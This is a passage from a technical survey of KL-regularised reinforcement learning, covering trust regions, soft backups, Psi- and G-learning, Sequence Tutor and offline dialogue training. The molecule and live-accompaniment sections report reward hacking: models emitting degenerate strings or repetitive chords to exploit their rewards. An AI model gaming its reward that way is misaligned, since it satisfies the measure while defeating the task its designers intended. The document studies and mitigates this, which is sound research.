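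Peters and colleagues compared REPS with ordinary policy gradients and with natural gradients, which use Kakade's measure. Although they tuned the settings of both for the best performance, REPS did better on all three problems, averaged over 150 runs. On the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, REPS also learned faster than SARSA, a standard value-learning method. They attribute this result to faster value estimation and to multiplying by the previous policy at each update, which removes bad actions sooner.

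The simulated table tennis results were less favourable. The robot had a large set of strokes, and REPS trained the network that selected and combined them, with a reward of 1 for each successful hit. When the initial policy succeeded about 24% of the time, training could stall quickly at about 39%. With a better initial policy, it reached up to about 59%. Peters and colleagues describe the first outcome as premature convergence, the problem they had set out to solve. The bound slows the loss of alternatives, but it cannot supply data on strokes that the initial policy rarely tries. A suitable ε depends on the problem and the number of samples, and too large a value can destroy the policy.

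Some of this sensitivity remained in later versions. Van Hoof and colleagues taught a real robot to swing up a pendulum using only camera images, and most attempts with a learned policy succeeded. But training ended in a local optimum, both with images and with direct measurements of the robot's joint.

### From bounded steps to trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, arrived at a similar constraint by proving a lower bound on a new policy's performance. The bound starts from an easy estimate, which assumes the agent keeps visiting the same states as before, and subtracts a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. The constant is 4Aγ/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest difference between an action's value and the value of its state. With A = 1 and γ = 0.99 this is 39,600, and a penalty that strong permits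 only tiny steps. The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore limits the average divergence to a chosen value, called a trust region. It trained neural networks to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and to play Atari games. TRPO measures the divergence of the old policy from the new one, the reverse of the order in REPS, so the new policy can never drop an action completely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) tested a penalty that doubles when an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target divergence and halves when the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. This did worse than clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes clipping as a heuristic limit on the change between successive policies. The clipped algorithm, PPO,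 later became a common optimiser for RLHF, where it is used with a separate penalty for departing from a fixed model.

### Control as inference

A second line of work reached the moving reference by treating control as statistical inference. It builds on the formula from the previous section that weights each passive trajectory by exp(−total state cost). Kappen and colleagues choose the next move by adding up the weights of all the futures that follow each candidate. A program can compute these sums backwards from the end, one time step at a time. Statisticians call the partial sums messages, and here they are Todorov's desirabilities.

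This lets us use standard approximations from statistics when a problem is too large to solve exactly. Kappen and colleagues tried them on a hunting game in which one hunter can catch a hare, but catching a stag, worth five times as much, takes two. Ten hunters on a grid of 400 squares have about 10²⁶ possible joint positions. An approximate method called belief propagation still found plausible plans, which depended on the penalty strength. At a strength of 10, departures from a random walk were heavily penalized and every hunter went for a hare. At 0.1, the hunters cooperated to catch stags, except for a few who were too far away. The approximation took longer to converge as the penalty weakened, and at very low values it sometimes failed to.

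As the previous section explained, there may be no policy that produces the recommended distribution over next states. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a one-step example in which a controller pushes an object that also moves at random. The recommended distribution can be narrower than the one the random motion produces alone, and no policy can achieve this because pushing moves the centre of the distribution without narrowing it.

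In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (2012), the same researchers apply the KL cost to the choice of actions, so their method covers ordinary Markov decision processes. They assign each step an imaginary event, "the task went well", which has probability exp(−cost/β). At β = 1, a step that costs 1 goes well with probability 0.37. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given that every step went well is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(−total cost/β).

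Conditioning on success also raises the probability of good luck, such as fair wind in the earlier drone example, so a policy taken directly from these conditional probabilities is risk-seeking. Rawlik and colleagues observed this in a simulation where a moving cart swings a pole upright. The costs became much more variable as they lowered β, while at high β the results were similar to those of a conventional method.

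To avoid this, the optimiser can hold the system's dynamics fixed and choose the policy whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from the conditional distribution. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, explains that the control problem is equivalent to exact inference when the dynamics are deterministic and to variational inference when they are random. Variational inference finds the best approximation within a restricted family.

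### The soft backup

Applying the KL penalty to actions changes the Bellman equation. Let ρ(a|s) be the reference policy and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, with later penalties included. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over π of Σ π(a|s) [ Q(s, a) − β log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)) ]

As in Todorov's derivation, the square bracket must have the same value for every action at the optimum. That common value is V(s), so π(a|s) = ρ(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). These probabilities sum to one only if

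V(s) = β log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

and the equation for the action values becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

A backup calculates a state's value from the values of its successors. The ordinary backup takes the maximum over actions, while this soft version takes a log-sum-exp average, the reward counterpart of Todorov's soft minimum. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the reference is uniform, the soft value is 0.93 when β is 0.1, 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.51 when β is 10.

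The average over next states is now outside the logarithm, so the equation is generally no longer linear, as with Bušić and Meyn's correction. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, each action leads to one next state, and exp(V/β) again satisfies a linear equation like Todorov's.

In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues justify the same penalty differently, treating the KL divergence as a measure of the resources an agent uses to move from default choice probabilities to better ones. In their account, β reflects the agent's limited resources rather than the reliability of data or the difficulty of the mathematics.

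### Ψ-learning

For a fixed reference, the soft backup solves the penalised problem. Rawlik and colleagues wanted to solve the original problem without the penalty, so they repeated the optimisation, using each new policy as the next reference. Keeping the current policy incurs no penalty, so any policy that does better on reward minus penalty must earn more reward. Expected reward therefore rises in every round until it stops changing. In 2010 they conjectured that the policies approach an optimal one, and by 2012 they had proved this, provided that the initial policy gives every action some probability.

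The proof also shows that the shortfall in reward from the best policy, summed over all rounds, is at most β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the initial one. In the two-action problem with β = 1, this bound is ln 2, or about 0.69. The probability of the better action goes from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the actual total shortfall is 0.46.

Ψ-learning carries out this process from samples. With rewards divided by β, each observed transition from s to s′ leads to the update

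Ψ(s, a) ← Ψ(s, a) + α [ r + γ Ψ̄(s′) − Ψ̄(s) ], where Ψ̄(s) = log Σ exp Ψ(s, a)

and α is a learning rate. The current policy is exp(Ψ(s, a) − Ψ̄(s)). If α is 1, the new entry is therefore the log of the action's previous probability plus its reward and the discounted soft value of the next state. Exponentiating and renormalising the entries tilts the previous policy towards the better actions.

Ψ-learning subtracts the soft value of the state in this update, where Q-learning subtracts the entry's own old value, so differences between actions accumulate. In the two-action problem with no later states, the entries are 0.31 and −0.69 after one round, 0.69 and −1.31 after two, and 0.87 and −2.13 after three. The first approaches the true reward of 1. The second falls without limit, so it doesn't estimate the value of the worse action. Azar, Gómez and Kappen independently developed the same update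 under the name dynamic policy programming.

Rawlik and colleagues compared Ψ-learning with Q-learning on a grid with obstacles, where moves succeeded with probability 0.8 and each step cost 1. Both algorithms learned from random behaviour and reached the same final error, but Ψ-learning consistently needed fewer samples. It improved further when it followed its own current policy instead of acting randomly. The setting was harder than in Todorov's Z-learning experiments because the algorithm had to learn a value for every action in every state.

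They also tested a version for continuous actions on balancing a pole on a cart. From an uninformed start, Ψ-learning found a stabilising policy within 400 episodes, while policy-gradient methods did not reliably learn good policies. To compare the methods directly, they then started both Ψ-learning and a leading natural-gradient method from the policies that Ψ-learning had found. Ψ-learning improved faster and reached a lower cost. With a richer set of features, the gradient method failed to find good policies, and Ψ-learning did no better than before.

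### G-learning and the winner's curse

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) uses a uniform reference to correct a bias in Q-learning. Q-learning takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, and the highest estimate is often one whose error happens to be positive. If nine actions in a state are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking action appears on average about 1.5 better than it is. Updates then pass this error on to preceding states.

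Averaging over a uniform policy avoids the curse but undervalues states where one action really is better. A soft backup lies between the two, and Fox and colleagues show that some penalty strength makes the biases cancel. The correct strength changes as the estimates improve and is unknown in practice. Their algorithm, written here for rewards and with β as the penalty strength, is

G(s, a) ← (1 − α) G(s, a) + α [ r + γβ log Σ ρ(a′|s′) exp(G(s′, a′)/β) ]

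With a very large β this learns the values of the uniform policy, and with β close to zero it becomes Q-learning. Fox and colleagues move gradually from the first to the second by increasing 1/β in proportion to the number of updates. In one of their tests, β fell to 1 after 10,000 updates and to 0.04 after 250,000.

The penalty is therefore temporary even though the reference is fixed. In the two-action problem, n rounds of a moving reference with penalty strength β produce the same policy as a fixed uniform reference with strength β/n. Ψ-learning and G-learning thus both end at the ordinary optimum. A policy stays near its reference permanently only if both the reference and the penalty strength stay fixed.

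Each G-learning update partly overwrites the old entry, so early errors fade and every action keeps a usable value estimate. In Ψ-learning, however, an early error in the difference between two actions persists until later updates outweigh it. Fox and colleagues consider this a drawback similar to that of Q-learning.

Fox and colleagues ran their main test on an 8 × 8 grid with walls and nine possible moves, each of which could end in a random slide to a neighbouring square. In the first version, every step cost 1. In the second, costs had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. In the third, the mean cost of each action was random, between 1 and 3, and the standard deviation was 4. They ran six algorithms 100 times each for 250,000 updates. In both versions with noisy costs, G-learning's values had the least bias and the smallest absolute error, and it produced the best policy. Its competitors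 included Ψ-learning and Double Q-learning, an earlier remedy for the same bias.

Learning the values of the uniform policy initially beat Q-learning in every version and then fell behind, which supports starting with a strong penalty. Fox and colleagues tuned the schedule for each problem, using five preliminary runs to choose how fast β should fall, and the chosen rates differed by a factor of up to 1,000. All the tests used small problems with a table of values, so they did not show how a neural network would behave under the same schedule.

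In a second test, the agent walked along a cliff while taking a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its random actions sometimes took it over the edge. G-learning kept farther away early in learning. Next to the cliff, the agent must rule out one of four moves to stay safe, which adds at least ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, of divergence from the uniform policy at every step. Farther away, a random move does little harm, so the agent can stay close to the uniform policy.

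Penalising divergence from a uniform policy rewards randomness, because the divergence equals the log of the number of actions minus the policy's entropy. This special case is usually called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Fox and colleagues chose the uniform policy because it represents no prior knowledge, but their equations allow any reference. For example, a reference that gives a low probability to walking into walls, because such moves are usually bad, discourages them without forbidding them. They advise putting all available knowledge into the reference and nothing more, since an incorrect one can slow learning. *Sequence Tutor* later used a network trained on real melodies as its reference.

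## When the reference is a pretrained network: Sequence Tutor on melodies and molecules

In the summer of 2016, Natasha Jaques interned with Magenta, a Google Brain team working on music generation. The team used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which produce a melody one note at a time, using a memory of the earlier notes. These networks predicted the next note well, but their melodies tended to repeat and wander. Magenta's *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares them to a network trained on Wikipedia whose text was spelled correctly but moved from sisters to submarines to Tuscany within a paragraph.

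Rules of composition, such as staying in one key, can describe part of what is missing. But any short list of rules is incomplete, and a network trained only to obey it could settle on one simple tune that satisfies every rule. In a 2023 interview on the Talk RL podcast, Jaques described the same problem with molecules. A network trained on known molecules doesn't produce optimised ones, while optimising only for ease of synthesis produces long chains of carbon that are useless as drugs. KL control can combine learning from data with optimising for rules, using the rules as the reward and the network trained on data as the reference.

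Jaques, Gu and colleagues presented the melody version at a workshop in December 2016, in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, and called it RL Tuner. In 2017 Jaques and colleagues extended the method to molecules and renamed it *Sequence Tutor*.

### Earlier methods used the pretrained network only as a start

Reinforcement learning had already improved RNNs that generate text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used it in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* to address two faults of maximum-likelihood training. The network learns to continue correct text, but when it generates, it must continue its own output, including any mistakes. The training loss also scores one word at a time, whereas researchers judge the whole output with measures such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

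Their algorithm, MIXER, begins with ordinary pretraining, then applies REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps ordinary training for the rest. The part trained with REINFORCE grows in stages until it covers the whole sentence. Pretraining was essential because REINFORCE from random weights never converged in a reasonable time. A random network chooses among about 10,000 words at every step, and pretraining reduced this to the equivalent of about 50.

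MIXER raised BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, but by the last stage nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the pretrained network. That is harmless if the reward is the real goal, but other qualities can suffer. In summarisation, training on ROUGE, which counts the word pairs recovered from a human-written headline, raised ROUGE from 13.0 to 16.2 but lowered BLEU from 8.2 to 5.8. Training on BLEU instead raised BLEU to 9.3.

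*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) also optimised BLEU, using a second network that is given the correct translation and estimates the value of each word. Jaques and colleagues point out that such methods assume a complete specification of the task reward, which nobody has for music.

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had already made a pretrained network part of the reward. They rewarded a chatbot for replies that were easy to answer and added new information, but these criteria alone could favour ungrammatical replies. They therefore gave half the reward's weight to a coherence score, which included the log-probability of the reply under the pretrained model. The simplest version of RL Tuner uses a similar reward.

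### A trained copy, a slow copy and a frozen copy

The pretrained melody network has a single layer of 100 long short-term memory (LSTM) cells. It generates one of 38 events for each sixteenth-note step. Thirty-six are pitches, covering three octaves. The other two are "note off", which ends a note, and "no event", which lets a note or a rest continue. Jaques and colleagues trained the network on single-line melodies from 30,000 songs, and it reached 92% accuracy in predicting the next event on validation data.

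Reinforcement learning then starts from three copies of this network. The first, the Q-network, is trained to estimate the total future reward for each possible next event. Training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The second copy, the target network, provides that next-state value. It moves only 1% of the way towards the Q-network at each update, because the target would otherwise shift with every change to the estimates. The third copy, the Reward RNN, stays frozen. Given the melody so far, it outputs the probability p(a|s) that the original network assigns to the chosen event.

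The Q-network trains on steps drawn at random from a store of past experience, so its data may come from older versions of the policy. This makes the method off-policy, unlike MIXER, which learns from sentences that the current network generates.

### From a log-prior reward to a KL penalty

The simplest learner adds the frozen network's log-probability to the reward from the rules:

r(s, a) = log p(a|s) + r_T(s, a)/c

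Here r_T is the task reward, and c plays the part of the penalty strength β. Ordinary Q-learning on this sum has the target

log p(a|s) + r_T(s, a)/c + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

An event that the pretrained network considers unlikely lowers the total, so this looks like a penalty for departing from the reference. It lacks one part of the KL divergence, though. Leaving out the discount, the two objectives are

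log-prior reward: the average of Σ [ r_T/c + log p(a|s) ]

KL control: the average of Σ [ r_T/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s) ]

The extra term, −log π, averages to the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its choices are. Without this term, the expected total in any state is a weighted average of fixed numbers, one for each event, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the event with the largest number and is deterministic, apart from ties. With the term included, the gain per unit of probability added to an event grows without bound as that event's probability approaches zero, because −log π does. The optimal policy therefore gives some probability to every event that the reference allows.

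Suppose the reference gives three notes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward from the rules, divided by c, is 1 for the third note and 0 for the others. The log-prior learner scores the notes −0.51, −1.20 and −1.30, so it always plays the first. KL control multiplies 0.1 by e and renormalises, which gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. If the rules add no reward, KL control reproduces the reference, while the log-prior learner still plays only the first note.

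To optimise the full KL objective, Jaques and colleagues used the soft backup with the pretrained network as the reference. With rewards measured in units of c, G-learning becomes

G(s, a) = r_T(s, a)/c + γ log Σ p(a′|s′) exp(G(s′, a′)), with π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) exp(G(s, a))

There is no average over next states, since adding a note to a melody has only one result. Now define Ψ(s, a) = log p(a|s) + G(s, a). Then p × exp(G) is simply exp(Ψ), and the same equation reads

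Ψ(s, a) = log p(a|s) + r_T(s, a)/c + γ log Σ exp(Ψ(s′, a′)), with π(a|s) ∝ exp(Ψ(s, a))

Each learner minimises the squared difference between the two sides of its equation. The Ψ target is the same as the log-prior target, except that a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum. For the three notes above, the maximum is −0.51 and the log-sum-exp is 0.16.

The reference and c stay fixed here, unlike in the original versions of both algorithms, so the solution remains a compromise between the rules and the data.

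In exact arithmetic, Ψ-learning and G-learning produce the same policy, but the Ψ-network has to represent all of it, while the G-network represents only a correction that the program combines with the frozen network's probabilities at each step. This affects whether the pretrained weights are a good starting point. Li and colleagues had rejected Q-learning for dialogue because action values can differ from a pretrained network's outputs by orders of magnitude, which makes its weights a bad initialization. When the task reward is zero, the pretrained log-probabilities already solve the Ψ-learning equation, whereas the solution for G is zero everywhere. A G-network that starts from the pretrained weights therefore counts the reference twice and begins with a policy proportional to the square of the pretrained probabilities, which turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

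The discount factor was 0.5 for melodies and 0.95 for molecules. At 0.5, a reward one beat later counts for 1/16 of its value, and a reward one bar later for less than 1/50,000, so the choice of each note depends almost entirely on the next few steps. At 0.95, a reward 20 characters later keeps 36% of its value. Discounting also shrinks the KL penalties that follow a choice, so Todorov's formula for whole trajectories no longer holds exactly.

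### Teaching the rules of melody

The rules came partly from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. They rewarded melodies for staying in key, starting and ending on the tonic (the key's home note), moving by small steps and harmonious intervals, and following a large leap with movement in the opposite direction. The highest and lowest notes should each occur only once, no note should sound more than four times in a row, and the melody should not correlate strongly with itself a few beats later. The rules also rewarded motifs, defined as bars with at least three different notes, and their repetition.

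Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies with each model, using c = 0.5 for the three learners.

| Measure | Pretrained | Log-prior Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes excessively repeated | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
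| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The largest improvements were in repetition and motifs. The pretrained network had 92% accuracy, yet nearly two-thirds of its notes were excessively repeated. All three learners almost eliminated this repetition. Motifs also became more common, which means that bars were more varied, but melodies still almost never returned to an earlier motif.

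The sizes of the rewards explain some of the differences. Each excessive repetition was penalized by 100, or 200 nats after division by c, which is far more than any preference of the pretrained network could offset. The reward for a unique highest or lowest note was only 3, given at the end of the melody. Jaques and colleagues think this small reward is most likely why the measure did not improve. The discount probably contributed, because one bar before the end it reduces those 3 points, or 6 nats, to less than 0.0001.

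Jaques and colleagues measured how much the networks had retained from the songs by averaging log p(a|s) for their melodies under the frozen network. For a comparison network trained on the rules alone, the average fell to −3.65, equivalent to a probability of about 0.026 per event, or 1 in 38. Its choices were essentially random, judged by the pretrained network's probabilities. All three anchored learners kept higher averages, even after 3 million training steps. This confirms that the log-prior term worked as intended, but because the learners were rewarded for the same quantity, it is little evidence of whether the music was better.

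G-learning had the highest average of all and the worst results on several rules. Its melodies were energetic and chaotic, with runs of repeated notes. Jaques and colleagues attribute the repetition to mixing in the pretrained network's probabilities directly, since that network gives repeated notes high probability. But the ideal Ψ policy includes the same probabilities, so the gap between G-learning and Ψ-learning must come from how the networks learned. Starting G-learning from p² may have made the repetition worse.

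Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk listened to pairs of melodies and chose the one they preferred in each. Across 192 ratings, all three learners did significantly better than the pretrained network. Melodies from log-prior Q-learning and Ψ-learning also beat those from G-learning, with no significant difference between the first two. The test did not include the network trained on rules alone, so the ratings show that the rules improved the melodies but not that the anchor did. They also give no sign that the missing entropy term mattered.

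Jaques and colleagues set c to 0.5 because they found the resulting melodies more pleasing, although a larger c kept all the models closer to the data.

### Molecules and an exploited reward

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES, in which creatine is CN(CC(=O)O)C(=N)N. Jaques and colleagues trained a network on such strings with the same settings as for melodies, but only about 30% of the strings it generated represented valid molecules.

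They rewarded validity, ease of synthesis, logP and the Quantitative Estimate of Drug-likeness (QED). LogP compares how readily a molecule dissolves in octanol (an oily alcohol) and in water. QED combines several properties into a score based on chemists' ideas of what a drug should look like. They also penalised carbon rings with more than six atoms, following earlier work.

The model found ways to exploit this reward. It could repeatedly generate the single character N, which stands for ammonia, or a long chain of carbon atoms (CCCCC...), which has an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues therefore penalized any string shorter than the shortest in the training data and any run of carbons longer than the longest there, then trained the final model with c = 2.85.

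| Measure | Pretrained | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| Mean QED | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Mean penalty for difficulty of synthesis | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Mean ring penalty | −0.096 | −0.001 |

The paper labels the results column "Q", although its text says that the experiment used Ψ-learning, the best of the three methods on melodies. Either way, the gains were uneven. LogP rose from 2.07, where a molecule is about 120 times as concentrated in octanol as in water, to 4.21, where the ratio is about 16,000. Drug-likeness fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explain that the model produced simplistic molecules with more carbon. Simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well on logP and ease of synthesis, and carbon is very common under the pretrained network,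 so the reference did little to discourage such molecules.

A KL penalty discourages an exploit but doesn't rule it out. Ignoring the discount, a policy that always produces one string with reference probability 1 in 1,000 has a divergence of 6.9 nats. At c = 2.85, that offsets about 20 units of reward, so the policy still gains by exploiting a reward error worth more than that. The extra rules for short strings and carbon chains therefore discouraged exploits that the KL penalty could not prevent, but even with the penalty and the rules, the molecules were too simple.

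### Matching a tilted prior

Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid both the handwritten rules and the simplistic molecules. Their reference was a much stronger network, with three layers of 1,024 units, trained on 1.5 million structures from ChEMBL, a chemical database. 94% of the strings it generated were valid.

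They gave every complete string A a score S(A) between −1 and 1 and defined a target for its log-probability:

log P_target(A) = log P_prior(A) + σ S(A)

This is exponential tilting of whole molecules, with σ as the inverse of the penalty strength. A second network, the agent, starts as a copy of the prior, generates strings, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its log-probability for each string and the target. The gradient of each squared difference is 2(log P_agent − log P_target) ∇log P_agent. Averaged over the agent's own strings, this is twice the gradient of KL(P_agent||P_prior) − σ × (expected score), so the method is another form of KL control.

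In their first experiment, valid molecules without sulphur scored 1, molecules with sulphur scored −1 and invalid strings scored 0. They compared the agent with two REINFORCE baselines, one trained on the score alone and the other on the score plus the prior's log-probability. Like log-prior Q-learning, the second baseline lacks the entropy term.

| Measure | Prior | Agent | Score only | Score plus log-prior |
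|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Mean molecular weight | 371 | 367 | 585 | 232 |
| Mean calculated logP | 3.36 | 3.37 | 11.3 | 3.05 |
| Mean rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 |

The score-only network produced mostly chains of carbon, which contain no sulphur. Adding the log-prior made such chains score poorly but led to small, simple molecules. Each extra character has a probability below one and so lowers the total log-prior, which favours short strings when nothing rewards variety. The agent learned to avoid sulphur while the other average properties barely changed. The entropy term seems to matter here, unlike in the melody study. Olivecrona and colleagues also tried adding an entropy bonus to the log-prior version, but this made it worse at producing valid strings.

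With σ = 2, tilting multiplies the weight of each sulphur-free molecule by e² and the weight of each molecule containing sulphur by e⁻². The formula therefore predicts that the sulphur-free share will rise from 66% under the prior to 99%, and the agent reached 98%. The task was easy, however, because most of the prior's molecules were already sulphur-free.

A harder test used similarity to the painkiller celecoxib as the score, after the researchers had removed celecoxib and its close relatives from the prior's training data. Celecoxib then had a prior log-probability of −19.2. A version without one methyl group had −15.2, but its similarity was only 0.87, which gave it a score of 0.74. With σ = 15, the targets are −19.2 + 15 = −4.2 and −15.2 + 11.1 = −4.1, which are nearly equal. After 1,000 training steps, each of the two molecules made up about a third of the output. Anchoring the agent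 to the prior did not stop it from finding a molecule that the prior would almost never generate, but reaching that molecule required a strong enough reward.

Olivecrona and colleagues also used as the reward a trained classifier that predicted whether a molecule would act on the dopamine D2 receptor, a drug target. The prior's training data contained no known actives for this receptor. Training with σ = 7 raised the share of generated molecules predicted to be active from 2% to 96%. The agent also generated 7% of the confirmed actives in a held-out test set, compared with 0.3% for the prior, so at least part of the gain was real. The claim that the other molecules are active depends on the classifier's accuracy.

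### Chords for live musicians

Later work applied reinforcement learning to live accompaniment. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), with Jaques as a senior author, trained a network to play chords under a melody without access to the notes still to come. Rewarded for how well its chords fitted the melody, the network learned to repeat a few simple ones that fitted but gave a musician little to respond to.

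The training included a KL penalty toward a network that sees the whole melody in advance. Previous work had found that anchoring to the pretrained accompanist, the starting point for training, failed to produce a good model for live playing. Wu and colleagues still found the penalty insufficient to prevent the collapse. This could happen if the reference gives high probability to repeated notes, as the 2016 melody network did, because the penalty for repetition is then small.

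They therefore added a second reward from a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated chord sequences from real ones. If D is its estimate of the probability that a sequence is real, the added reward is −log(1 − D). Monotonous progressions are easy to recognise as generated, so they get little of this reward, while realistic chords that ignore the melody lose the original reward. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, but after a warm-up it updates only while the average reward it gives is above 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Without this limit, it could become so accurate that the policy would have nothing useful to learn from. In simulations and in sessions with 12 expert musicians, the added reward produced more varied chords that also fitted the melody better, and the musicians felt more in control of the music.

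## Offline dialogue training: the pretrained prior as a guard against value errors

Sequence Tutor could generate melodies on demand and score them immediately against its rules, but a chatbot that learns from people has to wait for their replies, and some people will teach it to be abusive. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, cite a Microsoft chatbot that turned abusive within 24 hours in 2016. They trained only on conversations they had already collected, an approach called offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, so that they could test each model before the public used it.

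*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) introduced Way Off-Policy learning. The method keeps the objective of Sequence Tutor but uses the pretrained reference for another purpose, to guard against wrong value estimates for replies that the dataset hardly contains.

### Errors that fixed data never correct

In principle, Q-learning can learn from data that any policy produced. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed that this can fail badly with neural networks. In one experiment, an agent learned to control a simulated hopping robot while a second agent learned from the same data without ever controlling the robot. The second agent did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour quickly came to prefer actions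 that the expert did not take, and its value estimates diverged.

Offline Q-learning is prone to extrapolation error. The maximum in the Q-learning target runs over every action in the next state, including actions that never appear with that state in the data. The network outputs values for these actions too, but no observed reward constrains them. The maximum favours values that are too high, which is the bias G-learning was designed to correct. An offline agent can't correct the error by trying the overrated action and observing the result, as an online agent can.

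Language makes the problem worse because the dialogue models choose among 20,000 tokens at every step, whereas a typical game offers about eight actions. In the earlier example of nine equally good actions, errors with a standard deviation of 1 made the best-looking action appear 1.5 better than it was. With 20,000 actions, the figure is about 4. If the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives an overestimate of 0.33 for two actions and 0.9999 for 20,000, before discounting. Also, after the first few words of a reply, a dataset of tens of thousands of exchanges will usually contain only one next word for a given history, so the other 19,999 are untested.

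### What the two KL terms do to a bad estimate

As in Sequence Tutor, the learner maximises the average of Σ [ r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s) ], where p is now a pretrained dialogue model. Both studies set c to 2.

The log-prior term, log p, penalizes improbable words. Suppose a sensible next word has a reference probability of 0.2 and a nonsensical one has a probability of one in a million. Their log-probabilities differ by 12.2, so at c = 2 the nonsensical word scores higher than the sensible one only if its estimated value is more than 24 units of reward higher. The term gives much less protection against ordinary words, since a word with probability 0.1 needs an advantage of only 1.4 units.

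The entropy term, −log π, replaces the maximum with the soft backup. If the 20,000 equally good words have equal reference probabilities, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 after division by c, the soft value is about 0.5 too high, compared with 4 for the maximum. Jaques and colleagues also wanted the entropy term to preserve variety, since dialogue models tend to repeat a few dull replies.

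This protection is incomplete because training adds log p(a|s) only for words that occur in the data, so the scores of other words depend on how the network generalises. Ψ-learning starts from the pretrained weights, which already give these words sensible scores, so the prior's protection comes partly from initialisation.

### A lower bound from dropout

The third safeguard makes the value estimates pessimistic. Dropout turns off a random share of a network's units on each pass, so repeated passes on the same input give different outputs. Their spread is a rough measure of uncertainty. Way Off-Policy learning runs the target network five times and keeps the lowest value for each next word. The five values should nearly agree where data are plentiful, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate mainly where data are scarce.

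Suppose again that 20,000 words are equally good and that each pass makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20,000 minima is then about 1.2 too high, well below the 4 with a single pass. Real passes share the same weights, however, and taking the minimum does not remove an error common to all five.

### Restricting the choice instead of pricing it

The main competing method was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced for robots. In BCQ, a generative model proposes actions similar to those in the data, another network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proved that when the problem is deterministic and the values are stored in a table, BCQ does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the data.

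Jaques and colleagues built DBCQ, a discrete version of batch-constrained Q-learning, for dialogue. It samples several words from the pretrained dialogue model and picks the one with the highest value. DBCQ uses the same pretrained model and dropout bound as their KL-control method.

Once DBCQ has sampled a word, the word's probability no longer affects whether it is chosen. If DBCQ samples ten words at a time, a word with probability 0.01 is among them about 10% of the time. If that word's value is badly overestimated, DBCQ chooses it whenever it is sampled, so the bot says it about ten times as often as the dialogue model would. Jaques and colleagues add that the value network in DBCQ does not include the prior, so it drifts during training until its values for plausible language are unrealistic. In their conversations, DBCQ produced varied but nearly random text.

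The comparison also covered two small control problems, Cartpole and Acrobot. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, Way Off-Policy learning did best with every kind of dataset. Ordinary Q-learning failed when the data came only from an expert, and DBCQ did worse when the data were noisy, because it sampled actions from a model that imitated poor behaviour.

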